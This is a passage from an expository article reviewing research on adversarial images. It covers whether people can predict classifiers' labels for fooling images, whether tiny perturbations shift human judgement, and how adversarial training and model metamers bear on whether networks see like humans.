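| Altered digits | Nine other digits | 164 | 89% | 73% |
| Photographs with a noise patch | Network's label or a random one | 195 | 87% | 100% |
| Three-dimensional objects | Network's label or a random one | 368 | 83% | 78% |

Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition predicts a network's labels better than researchers had assumed. They also inferred that people and networks use, or at least can use, some of the same image features.

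### Many people above chance, few images agreed on

In this table, "above chance" means any score higher than the chance score. Someone who guesses among 48 labels for 48 images will match the network once on average, so two matches are enough to put a person above chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) pointed this out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, where they reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's public data. Half of the people with exactly one match also counted as above chance. If everyone guessed at random, about 45% would count as above chance under this rule, because about 26% would get two or more matches and half of the 37% with one match would add another 19%.

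Everyone can score above chance even when people rarely agree with the network. Suppose 100 people all recognise the same two images out of 48, see nothing meaningful in the other 46, and label those at random. Each person gets the two they recognise right and about one more by luck. All 100 people then score above chance, but they agree with the network on only 6% of trials.

The real results were less extreme. People agreed with AlexNet more often than chance on 79% of the images in one experiment with 48 labels, whereas the imaginary group would do so on fewer than half. But the average person in that experiment still matched AlexNet on only 4.86 of the 48 images, and none of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched it on 24 or more.

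Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement for every experiment. Chance agreement differs between the tasks, so the last column below adjusts for it in the same way as error consistency does. The adjusted figure is the share of trials on which people would have to know the network's answer if they guessed at random on the rest.

| Experiment | Average agreement | Chance | Agreement beyond chance |
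|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned, random alternative | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| Patterned, network's second choice | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| Patterned, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Patterned, "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Static-like | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |
| Altered digits | 16% | 11.1% | 6% |
| Photographs with a noise patch | 73.5% | 50% | 47% |
| Three-dimensional objects | 59.6% | 50% | 19% |

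People did well with the noise patches because some of the patches look like tiny pictures of the thing the network reports, a resemblance already noted in the paper that introduced the attack. They did worst with the digits, although 89% of the people in that experiment were above chance.

*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019) uses the same data but counts only scores that are statistically distinguishable from guessing. By this standard, 81% of people beat chance in the first experiment, 31% when the alternative was the network's second choice, and 16% for the three-dimensional objects. These figures are much lower than the original ones, but the standard is also much stricter. At most about one guesser in 40 would pass it, compared with nearly half under the original. The test also has little power when there are few trials. With eight static-like images, a person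 needed five matches to pass, and only 8% managed it. The more damaging finding is that people mostly answered "8" for the digits, whatever the network's answer was.

*eLife* published the peer review alongside Dujmović and colleagues' paper. Firestone was one of the reviewers and evidently wrote a long set of comments, in which he compared the experiments to a test of a diet that someone has called totally ineffective. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the claim is false, even if each loses only a little. Likewise, if nearly everyone matches the network more often than chance, the images cannot be totally unrecognisable.

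The comparison is sound, and Dujmović and colleagues agreed that the two measures address different questions. But they pointed out that Nguyen and colleagues had claimed only that unrecognisable images are possible, not that every image from their search is unrecognisable. They also thought Zhou and Firestone had claimed more than the diet comparison supports, for instance by describing the results as "surprisingly universal agreement" with the machine, a description the average figures do not support.

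### How the other labels change the score

In a *forced choice*, an observer must pick one of the labels offered, so the score depends on the alternatives. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the 48 patterned images and 200 new participants, who chose among four labels for each image. For half the participants, the researchers drew the three alternatives at random from the original 48 labels. For the other half, they picked alternatives from all of ImageNet that seemed to share a visible feature with the image. For instance, AlexNet labelled an image with a bright orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

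People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, and 28.5% of the time when they were similar, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. The network had chosen its label from all 1,000 available with more than 99% confidence.

Suppose a person notices only the image's orange glow, which fits just four of ImageNet's labels, including "volcano". If the three alternatives to "volcano" are chosen at random, they will seldom include another of those four, so the person will nearly always pick "volcano". If the alternatives are the other three labels that fit, the person will have to guess, and their score will fall to 25% even though they see the image the same way.

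Zhou and Firestone used AlexNet's second choice to deal with this problem, and took the result as evidence that people notice "deeper features" than colour. But Dujmović and colleagues point out that the network's second choice is not necessarily the label that people find hardest to rule out. "Pretzel" is hard to rule out when the network's first choice is "bagel", but the second choice may be easier to rule out for other images.

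In the peer review, Firestone objected that Dujmović and colleagues had chosen labels that looked right to them and then found that other people agreed. The researchers accepted that this was a danger and did not claim that agreement would fall to chance if people could choose from all 1,000 labels. Their experiment shows that people often cannot tell which of several plausible labels the network gave, but it doesn't show that the network's label seems arbitrary to them.

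Networks, like people, often fail to single out the label that another network gives an image. AlexNet and GoogLeNet disagreed on most of the images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved using one of them. Images on which networks agree allow a fairer comparison, so Dujmović and colleagues added an experiment with 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled alike. People again chose the networks' label much more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but they chose it less than 25% of the time when the alternatives were similar.

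The test's design partly explains the low score. The researchers based the similar labels on names that 20 other people had suggested for the images, and had already removed any image that looked like a true example of its class. People who preferred those names would naturally pass over the network's label. Still, at least nine of the ten networks had agreed on a label other than the one people preferred, which is better evidence of a difference than an image made to fool a single network. All ten had learned from ImageNet, so the shared labels may reflect those photographs more than anything common to convolutional networks.

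### Readable and unreadable images

Agreement also varied greatly from image to image. In the "What is this?" experiment, Dujmović and colleagues found that it was no better than chance on 21 of the 48 images. The most popular human answer differed from AlexNet's on about four fifths of the 48. At the other extreme, the image labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chain-link fence, so it hardly counts as a fooling image.

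*Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2019), an early version of the work, reports a test with ten labels in which agreement on individual patterned images ranged from 5% to 59%. People's confidence ratings were far below the network's 99.6%.

High agreement on one image might mean that the network and people share an idea of what the class looks like. If so, people should agree with the network about as often on other images generated for the same class. Nguyen and colleagues' search had produced five images for each class, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the class. They then showed the chosen images to two new groups, with four labels to choose from for each image. The group shown the most typical images scored well above chance, while the group shown the least typical scored below it. The network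 was over 99% confident in its labels for both sets. In their reply to the reviewers, Dujmović and colleagues mention that 75% of people agreed with the network on one image labelled "tile roof", but only about 17% did on another.

Choosing the images this way made some difference between the groups almost certain, but it could not guarantee that the network would be equally confident in images that people found so unlike the class. The network was evidently responding to something in the less typical images that people either missed or did not connect with the class.

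Agreement also depends on the kind of image. With ten labels to choose from, people would agree with the network 10% of the time by guessing. They agreed on about 26% of the fooling images made for ImageNet networks. For images made to fool a network trained on MNIST digits, agreement was 13.5% when the images were patterned and 10.4% when they looked like static. People favoured the answers 0 and 1, which may partly explain the 13.5%.

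Dujmović and colleagues also made static-like images by starting from random pixels and following the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18 classified them with more than 99% confidence. They showed people three of these images at a time and asked which one matched a label. Agreement was at chance for both networks, and no image scored significantly above chance.

People had agreed with the machine more often on Zhou and Firestone's eight static-like images, probably because many of them contain a small, faint shape near the centre. Agreement on those images rose as the experiment went on, which Zhou and Firestone attributed to practice. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* suggests that people were ruling out images they had already used. That can't fully explain the agreement, because it was already about 25% on the first trial, and assigning eight labels to eight images at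 random, without repeating any, gives one match on average, or 12.5%.

The second premise of the argument requires only that *some* images be meaningless to people and yet get a confident label from a network. Many of the best-known fooling images turn out to be poor examples of this, but the new static images are good ones. In his review, Firestone accepted that people's answers for these images were at chance level, though he disagreed about the reason.

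His explanation is *acuity*, the fineness of detail that an observer can detect. People see an image through a screen and their eyes, while a network receives the exact pixel values. Zhou and Firestone had made the same point about a well-known photograph of a panda that a network labelled "gibbon" after a faint change to every pixel. They doubted that anyone could guess "gibbon", but thought the failure might reflect the limits of human eyes rather than how people recognise objects. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) examines the separate question of whether such faint changes affect people at all.

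Dujmović and colleagues reply that the same search produced both readable and unreadable patterned images, and it would be odd if the network relied on invisible detail only in the unreadable ones. Networks also fail on unusual poses and altered colours, which people can see well. This is a good answer for the patterned images but a weaker one for the static made by following the gradient, where the useful signal could well be too fine for people to see.

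### What a correct guess shows

A person can pick "baseball" for the patterned image with red lines on white without seeing a baseball, either by ruling out the alternatives or by noticing that the lines resemble a baseball's stitching. The resemblance does suggest that people and the network can respond to the same pattern. But it is limited evidence that they see alike, because an observer who recognised baseballs only by their stitching would see them very differently from one who also needed to see a round ball.

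Predicting a machine's answer is also a different task from naming what one sees, but people matched AlexNet on about 10% of the images in both tasks. Most likely, they chose whatever the image most resembled each time and had no special insight into machines. The digits are an exception because people could not give the answer they actually saw, so a match shows only what else the digit looked like to them.

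Zhou and Firestone agree that people probably did not recognise most of the images in the ordinary sense and would have struggled to name them without a list, but they argue that the results still matter. Labels and context also help people recognise unclear things in everyday life. The network, too, only picks the best label from a list, and nobody knows whether this is closer to recognition or to deliberate guessing. Finally, the attacks were designed without regard to human vision, unlike those in some experiments with briefly flashed images, so their design does not explain any agreement between people and the network.

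Their main reason is that people can make a distinction that these networks' outputs cannot show. A cloud can look *like* a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. A network with no "none of these" option has to give one of its labels in either case, so the label "bagel" need not mean that it mistakes the golden blob for a bagel. But this does not explain the results when people also had to choose the best match from a list. With 48 labels on the screen, their most common choice differed from AlexNet's for at least three quarters of the images.

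Zhou and Firestone also proposed a testable conjecture. People will tend to judge that an attack's images resemble the label the systems give them if the noise is visible, the images fool many systems, and those systems recognise ordinary pictures as well as people do. The 20 images that fooled at least nine networks come close to meeting these conditions, although older networks such as AlexNet are less accurate than people. Whether the conjecture holds for these images depends on what "resemble" means, because people thought the network's label fitted them better than a random label, but not better than the names other people had given them.

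## Whether tiny perturbations shift human judgement

Zhou and Firestone's participants could see most of the patterns they were judging, but in the adversarial examples that started the argument, people either miss the change or take it for noise. Nobody expects a person to guess "gibbon" for the altered panda, but a faint change might still influence people's judgements without their noticing. The argument's third premise, that people do not respond to such changes, therefore needs a separate test.

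There were good reasons to expect that tiny perturbations would not shift human judgement. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reported an early controlled test and described several of these reasons. An attacker cannot compute a gradient for the brain. The eye sees fine detail only near the centre of gaze and moves around a scene, whereas a network receives every pixel equally sharply. The visual cortex also has many feedback connections, which the networks lack. Finally, the panda's perturbation looks meaningless even when magnified, and it is too small for an ordinary image file to store.

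Other findings suggested that perturbations might affect people after all. Perturbations made to fool one network can also fool networks of different designs, especially when the attacker targets several networks at once. Some perturbations that still work when the picture is rotated or resized also look meaningful. For example, one that makes a network label a cat "computer" in all these versions adds features that look like computer parts.

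To show that adversarial perturbations transfer to people, an experiment must find that they cause more errors than comparable perturbations not aimed at the picture, or that they push people towards the class the attacker chose. Errors alone are not enough, because any noise can cause them. The picture must also still show the original object, since someone who says "dog" when a cat has been redrawn as a dog has not been fooled.

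### A glimpse of 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues used three pairs of familiar classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They attacked ten convolutional networks together by changing each picture along the gradient that raised the networks' average log-probability for the other class in the pair. They kept only the pictures that fooled all ten.

They also wanted the attack to use details that people could see, so they added a model of the retina to the networks and trained five of them with it in place. This layer blurs the picture increasingly towards its edges, as the eye does when someone looks at the centre. Because the gradient passes through the blur, changing details that the blur removes does not help the attack.

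The 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each. They then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". At this speed people make some mistakes even on unaltered photographs, so a small influence can show up as extra errors. The brain also has little time to use its feedback connections.

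Elsayed and colleagues changed pixel values by up to 32 out of 255, four times the usual limit for attacks on CIFAR-10. People could see the changes on the screen, but the researchers chose a size they judged too small to alter what people would call the picture given unlimited time.

Two controls tested whether the perturbations did more than damage the picture:

- In the *flip* condition, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This kept its size and overall texture but broke its alignment with the object. The flipped versions changed the answers of two networks not used in the attack on at most 1.5% of pictures, while the targeted attacks succeeded on 57% to 89%.
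- In the *false* condition, neither button was correct. For instance, people had to call an airplane a cat or a dog after the researchers had perturbed it towards one of the two. These changes were slightly larger, at 40 steps.

People made more errors with the aligned perturbations than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues, who report the same data as their first experiment, give a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference. The effect size was 0.66 standard deviations. Most participants worked on more than one pair of classes, which gave 91 individual results. Accuracy was lower with the aligned perturbations in 61 of them. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables but borderline for spiders and snakes. In the false condition, people chose the attacker's class significantly more than half the time for all three pairs.

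The flip control has a weakness, because an aligned perturbation may cover the details that distinguish a dog from a cat, while the flipped one falls elsewhere. The extra errors could then come from covering those details and not from any resemblance to the other class. Veerabadran and colleagues raised this possibility after testing the cat and dog pictures on 50 other people without a time limit. Their error rate was still higher with aligned perturbations (13.5%) than with flipped ones (8.9%).

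The false condition avoids this problem, because hiding part of an airplane should not make it look more like a dog than a cat. It is therefore better evidence that the effect depends on the target, although its changes were the most visible.

### Two altered pictures and no time limit

A perturbation may have little effect in ordinary viewing because people can answer from the visible object alone. To prevent this, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat. The pictures stayed on the screen until the person chose. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt their choice was arbitrary.

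The perturbations changed each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255. The researchers computed them on six networks together. They also made the perturbations keep working when the picture was rotated, resized or moved, because people took part online with different screens and viewing distances. Each person judged 96 pairs, plus eight easy ones as attention checks.

In the table, "cat" and "truck" stand for the various classes used. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for how often people chose the version the networks favoured, across all four sizes of change.

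| The two versions | People | Chose the version predicted by the networks |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 389 | 53–55% |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 55–57% |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object perturbed towards "truck" | 389 | 55–57% |

The result was above 50% for every class tested in each experiment, and it rose with the size of the change. A change of only 2 steps had a statistically reliable effect. But people made few errors when asked to name the object in a single altered picture, even at 16 steps.

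The later experiments show that the networks' perturbations still have some influence on people who have unlimited time, at least when the object gives no reason to choose either picture. Elsayed and colleagues had suggested that feedback in the brain might protect people who have enough time, or that such people might be vulnerable only to different perturbations.

Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the retinal model was important, partly because one altered image of a cat looked less like a dog when they left the retinal layer out. Veerabadran and colleagues later could not detect a reliably strong benefit from including it.

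### How small the effect is

At 2 steps, people in the last experiment chose the predicted picture 52% of the time. If each person saw the four perturbation sizes equally often, they judged 24 pairs at that size and chose the predicted picture about 12.5 times on average, compared with 12 for random guessing. That difference is too small to detect in one person's choices, but the 389 participants would have made more than 9,000 choices. With that many choices, random guessing would almost always give a result between 49% and 51%, so 52% is unlikely to be luck.

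A network given the same kind of two-way choice picked the option favoured by the perturbation 85.3% of the time, although the attacker had not used that network to compute the perturbation. People's 52% is more fairly compared with this figure than with the near-total success of attacks on a known network. Adjusted for guessing, as in the comparison of Zhou and Firestone's experiments, the figures are 4% for people and 71% for the network.

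Possible inattention among some participants cannot explain much of the gap. If people had guessed blindly on half the trials, they would have needed to choose the predicted picture on only 54% of the rest to reach the same average.

Veerabadran and colleagues also found no sign, in the spread of results across pictures, that the average hid a strong effect from a few of them. They then compared people's choices on each picture with the outputs of a network not used in the attack. The correlations were positive but weak, at 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments. Each picture received only about 24 judgements, so chance would typically move its score by about 10 percentage points, which could hide much of a real relationship.

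These results show that premise 3 is true in one sense and false in another. People still give the photograph its original label, so their category boundaries differ from the network's. But the perturbation does push their choices somewhat in the same direction as the network's.

### Edges, contrast or something like a cat

The networks and people might be responding to a pattern that both associate with cats. Or people might be using a simpler cue, such as sharper edges or stronger contrast, that happens to favour the predicted picture. The three experiments differ in how well they separate these explanations.

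When both pictures show a cat, the version made less cat-like may be blurrier. People would then choose the other because it is clearer, whatever the network uses to recognise cats.

A mirrored perturbation has the same size and overall amount of detail as the original. But a perturbation may be more noticeable when it lines up with the object, and in a separate test people found the aligned versions more distorted. Veerabadran and colleagues report that this difference did not explain which picture people chose as more cat-like.

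The strongest control is in the last experiment, where people saw the same two pictures with different questions. They tended to pick one picture when asked which looked more like a cat and the other when asked which looked more like a truck. Someone who always preferred the sharper or less distorted picture would choose the same one both times and score exactly 50%, so the effect must depend on the class named in the question.

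People may still have relied on fairly simple cues. Each of the four pairs of target classes combined an animal with a manufactured object (sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, elephant and clock). If one perturbation added faint irregular curves and the other added faint straight lines, people could choose correctly without detecting anything specific to cats, because irregular curves suit any of the four animals. The false condition of the 2018 study did pair cats with dogs, but its changes were much more visible.

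A simple cue of this kind, such as an edge or a texture, can also be a shared feature. If faint curves make both a person and a network lean towards "animal", the two respond to the same pattern, even though the network gives it far more weight. The results are evidence that people and networks have some features in common, but they don't show that those features are complex or that people rely on them much when naming objects.

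The studies also don't show that people respond to every kind of adversarial example. Both research groups attacked several networks together, which favours patterns that the networks share. A perturbation that exploits a quirk of one network, like those Nakkiran made, might have no effect on people.

#### Perturbations from convolutional networks and transformers

Veerabadran and colleagues also tested whether the effect depends on convolution. They compared convolutional networks with vision transformers trained on the same images and about equally accurate on ImageNet.

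In a version of the last experiment, people chose the predicted picture 51.5% of the time with perturbations from convolutional networks and 52.5% with those from transformers. Both results were reliably above chance, but the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.062).

The result was much clearer when 396 people directly compared two pictures, one perturbed using a convolutional network and the other using a transformer. Both perturbations were aimed at the same class, with changes of up to 16 steps, and people judged the transformer version more like that class on about 60–63% of trials. The transformer perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to prefer the picture whose perturbation had more of them, though the correlation was only 0.16. The transformers also classified images by shape rather than texture slightly more often than the convolutional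 networks did (46.9% compared with 41.7%). Veerabadran and colleagues suggested that this might explain why the transformer perturbations affected people more.

This direct comparison lacks the control that made the earlier experiment convincing. Both pictures had the same target, so the researchers could not reverse the question. Someone who picked whichever picture had more visible structure would choose the transformer's picture whether the target was a cat, dog, bird or bottle. The researchers checked for differences in brightness and contrast and found none, but that does not rule out a general preference for edges. The evidence that transformers are closer to people is therefore weaker than the 60–63% suggests. There is better evidence that perturbations from both kinds of network influence people, so the shared sensitivity cannot depend on convolution alone.

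### Brain responses to perturbed pictures

If people respond to a perturbation without noticing it, their brains must register it. Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, looked for signs of this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They scanned 14 people as they looked at 48 pictures, split equally among human faces, animal faces, natural objects and artificial objects.

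Each picture appeared in four versions. One was unaltered, one had random noise, and two had perturbations computed by separate attacks to make VGG-19 classify the picture as a gibbon. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and pressed a button if it was in the same category (animate or inanimate) as the one before. They were right 97.5% of the time with unaltered pictures, 99.2% with random noise, and 97.7% and 96.6% with the two attacks. The differences were not significant, and response times were about the same.

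This task could easily have missed a small influence. Half the pictures showed faces, and a gibbon is animate too, so a person who saw a gibbon in one of them would still have given the right answer. People also made so few errors overall that a slight shift on the other pictures would probably have gone undetected.

Han and colleagues used the scans to measure how much the brain's responses differed between every pair of pictures. The 48 pictures gave a list of 1,128 differences for each brain region and version. They made similar lists from the layers of VGG-19. If the brain and the network both respond similarly to two faces but differently to a face and a chair, their lists will tend to correlate.

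Han and colleagues compared the brain's lists with the network's average list for unaltered pictures. The correlation was significant in all six brain regions for one attack and in three for the other, but in none for the unaltered pictures or random noise. They suggested that the early visual cortex may respond differently to adversarial perturbations than to random noise, and that later processing corrects for the perturbations before they affect what people perceive.

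The pattern is hard to interpret, however. The brain's responses to perturbed pictures seemed to resemble a network's responses to unaltered pictures more closely than the brain's responses to unaltered pictures did. The brain's list for unaltered pictures also had small *negative* correlations with its lists for the other versions, even though all four versions showed the same 48 things. Han and colleagues attributed the small size of these correlations to noise in the fMRI signal. With only 14 people and two showings of each version, the study is a reason for further research but weak evidence for a correction mechanism.

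A second fMRI study, *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks and the Human Brain* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2021), also found that people recognised the original categories of perturbed photographs. In 2025, *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* still described the effect of targeted noise patterns on human brain responses as unknown.

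### Later evidence

No direct replication of either behavioural study seems to have appeared between 2024 and 2026. The two studies are also not fully independent, since they share several researchers and the later one includes the earlier one's data. The large online samples and the reversed questions make a chance result unlikely, but no other group has yet confirmed that changes of only 2 steps affect people.

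The closest later evidence concerns a different effect. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that common attacks on CIFAR-10 pictures often make people misclassify them too. It contrasts this with the 2018 study, in which people were generally unaffected when they had enough time. Pictures that mislead both people and networks are poor evidence that the two see differently.

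The attacker's choice of network may be part of the explanation. Perturbations computed on networks trained to resist attacks can change people's answers much more than those computed on ordinary networks, so small changes can shift human judgement by more than the slight bias found in 2023.

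## Whether networks trained to resist perturbations see more like people

Ordinary networks make some of their strange errors because they rely on patterns that a small change to an image can reverse. *Adversarial training* makes a network rely on such patterns much less, so researchers can use it to test how much the patterns matter. If reliance on these patterns is the main difference between networks and people, adversarially trained networks should respond to images more like people do.

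### Training on the worst change found

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average loss on the training pictures. Mądry and colleagues instead lower the loss on the most damaging version of each picture:

minimise over θ: E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where the maximum is over all δ in S

θ stands for the weights, *x* for a picture, *y* for its correct label and L for the loss. S is the set of allowed changes δ, for example those that change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, and E is the average over the pictures.

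The program alternates between the two parts of the formula. It first attacks the current network with projected gradient descent to find a damaging change to each picture in a small batch. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed pictures, which keep their original labels. The next batch needs a new attack because the weights have changed. With seven attack steps per picture, this takes about eight times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training.

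A low loss for every allowed change would mean that no allowed attack could succeed, but the program cannot guarantee this because it trains only on the changes that its search finds. Salvatore and colleagues, like many others, measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' best networks had a robust accuracy of 89% on MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3, and 46% on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 out of 255. In 2026, an adversarially trained network in Crawford and colleagues' experiments got 61.6% on CIFAR-10 with the same limit.

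*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives AutoAttack results for four adversarially trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs, with changes of up to 4 out of 255.

| Network | Design | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 74.7% | 49.7% |
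| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 79.7% | 62.3% |

In February 2025, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L were among the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Changes of this size still made each of them misclassify more than a third of the photographs.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, from 95.3% to 90.8% in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained ResNet-101 is less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50, a smaller network that got 76.2% in Zhang's tests. Larger networks can make up for this loss, and Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs much more capacity to resist strong attacks than to label ordinary pictures. Tsipras and colleagues' model of strong and weak cues suggests that accuracy falls because a robust network has to ignore weak cues that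 help predict the label.

### Perturbations that change what people report

Tsipras and colleagues also displayed their networks' gradients as pictures. An ordinary network's gradient looked like noise, while an adversarially trained network's gradient tended to follow the edges and other visible parts of the object. Large perturbations computed with the adversarially trained network made a picture look like one from another class. They judged this by eye, so it remained unclear how other people would label the pictures.

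Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this with perturbations computed from four versions of ResNet-50, one ordinary and three adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern afterward, and then chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

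The perturbations had an L2 norm of up to 30. Spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 values, a change of that size moves each value by about 20 steps out of 255, nearly twelve times as much as in Szegedy and colleagues' ostrich photographs. Gaziv and colleagues call it small because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and because random noise of the same size hardly affects people. In the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, people's error rate is 11.6% on unaltered pictures and 13.4% on pictures with the noise.

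People put about 90% of the pictures in a different category from the original when the perturbations came from the network trained at a budget of 3. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people's choices. When Gaziv and colleagues aimed the perturbations at a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph from that category, within the same budget, did not have this effect.

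The effect was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it did not depend on a short glimpse. People also chose the intended category 55% of the time when the researchers started from arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% of the time when the researchers started from random noise.

This effect is much larger than the 52% that Veerabadran and colleagues found with two-step changes, and it is strong evidence that people and robust networks respond to many of the same patterns. The search used no human data, and it had to find the rare changes of a given size that affect what people see. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) reports that similar perturbations also change the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys.

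The result does less to refute the opening section's argument than its size suggests, because the argument's first premise concerns changes that people can barely see or cannot see at all. If a perturbation makes a picture of a dog look like a bird to most people, they have not been fooled by such a change, because the picture now contains something like a bird. Gaziv and colleagues do refute the assumption that no change of this size alters people's answers.

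The match between people and the robust network was also incomplete. The fair comparison is between people and a second copy of the network, trained from different random starting weights, because the attack was computed for neither. The perturbation had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as the copy's. Stronger adversarial training did not bring the network closer to people either. Perturbations from the version trained at a budget of 10 affected people less, for their size, than those from the version trained at 3.

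#### Straighter paths through a video

Networks and people can also be compared on how they represent video. In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues treat the frames of a video as a series of points, either in pixel space or in the values a network layer computes. They measure how sharply the path through these points turns at each frame. For successive points x₁, x₂ and x₃, the turn is the angle between x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₂, and the average angle is the path's curvature. Earlier experiments found that natural videos follow a straighter path in human perception than in pixel space.

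Ordinary image-recognition networks made the path more curved than it was in the pixels, while most adversarially trained ones made it straighter. The robust network's probability for the correct label also varied less from frame to frame. Networks built to cope with image corruption or with small shifts did not straighten the path in this way.

This is a real resemblance to human vision, but only limited evidence that the networks see as people do. Adversarial training directly discourages a network's output from changing sharply when the pixels change slightly, and that alone may smooth the path, whatever features the network uses. A straight path also doesn't show how the network would label the things in the video.

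### Different pictures that a network treats as the same

A robust network gives the same answer to pictures that look the same to people. For the network to see like people, people should also recognise the same thing in pictures that the network treats as the same, but robustness does not guarantee this. For example, a device that only adds two pixel values responds very little to small changes in either value, yet it cannot distinguish 3 and 5 from 7 and 1.

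Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested the second condition in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. *Metamers* are physically different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. A *model metamer* is an image that produces nearly the same numbers in a layer of a network as a natural photograph does. To make one, the researchers record the photograph's numbers, start with an image of random noise, and adjust its pixels by gradient descent until its numbers nearly match.

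A metamer is a more demanding test than a fooling image because it has to match thousands of the network's activations for a photograph, while a fooling image only has to get a high probability for one class. If the match is close, the later layers give nearly the same results for both images, including the label. Adding a "none of these" option at the end of the network would not help it reject the metamer, because the final layer would have almost no information to distinguish the metamer from the photograph.

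Feather and colleagues showed people the metamers and asked which of 16 categories each belonged to. They did not ask whether a metamer looked identical to its photograph, because people could notice differences that have nothing to do with recognising the object. For ten ordinary networks, people recognised metamers from the early layers, which look like the original photographs. Recognition then fell from layer to layer, almost to chance, and many metamers from the last layers looked like noise. The result was similar for networks trained without labels and for networks trained on repainted pictures to rely less on texture.

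#### What adversarial training changes

All five adversarially trained networks in the main comparison produced more recognisable metamers than ordinary networks of the same design. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this benefit, so the improvement comes from the adversarial changes and not just from extra variety in the training pictures. But people still recognised the late-layer metamers less well than natural photographs. Having people choose among 16 categories probably inflated even these results, since they can often pick the right category for a severely distorted image.

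More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between robustness and recognisability (0.31, p = 0.099). They also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted attacks equally well. One blurred its feature maps before subsampling, much as Zhang had proposed, and the other began with filters modelled on the primate visual cortex. The version with blurring had much more recognisable metamers, mostly because of its middle layers.

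Other networks also fail to recognise many of the metamers that people cannot recognise. They rarely recognised metamers from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50, but recognised those from adversarially trained networks more often. Across the layers of all the networks, the metamers that other networks recognised most often were also the ones people recognised most often. Feather and colleagues concluded that each network is insensitive to some differences between images that other networks detect, and that adversarial training removes some of these insensitivities.

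If that is right, metamers that match several networks at once should be easier to recognise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers from the late layers of single networks remained unrecognisable, but that a search that switched between several convolutional networks could produce natural-looking ones. Menn and colleagues found something similar for perturbations by averaging over 270 networks. In both cases, what the networks share looks more meaningful to people than what any one of them responds to.

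People might have quirks of this kind too, but nobody can test this by making metamers for one person's brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that such quirks are unavoidable, since fairly simple changes to a network's training or design reduce them. Their doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people have none. Another limit of the test is that a system that merely copied the pixels would pass it without recognising anything.

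### When the answer should change

Adversarial training rewards a network for keeping its answer when an image changes within the budget, assuming that the correct label stays the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes that break this assumption, so that a person gives the image a new label but the robust network keeps the old one. They found such images even for networks mathematically proven to be robust within the budget. For these networks, the proof guarantees the failure because it rules out the change of answer that people would make.

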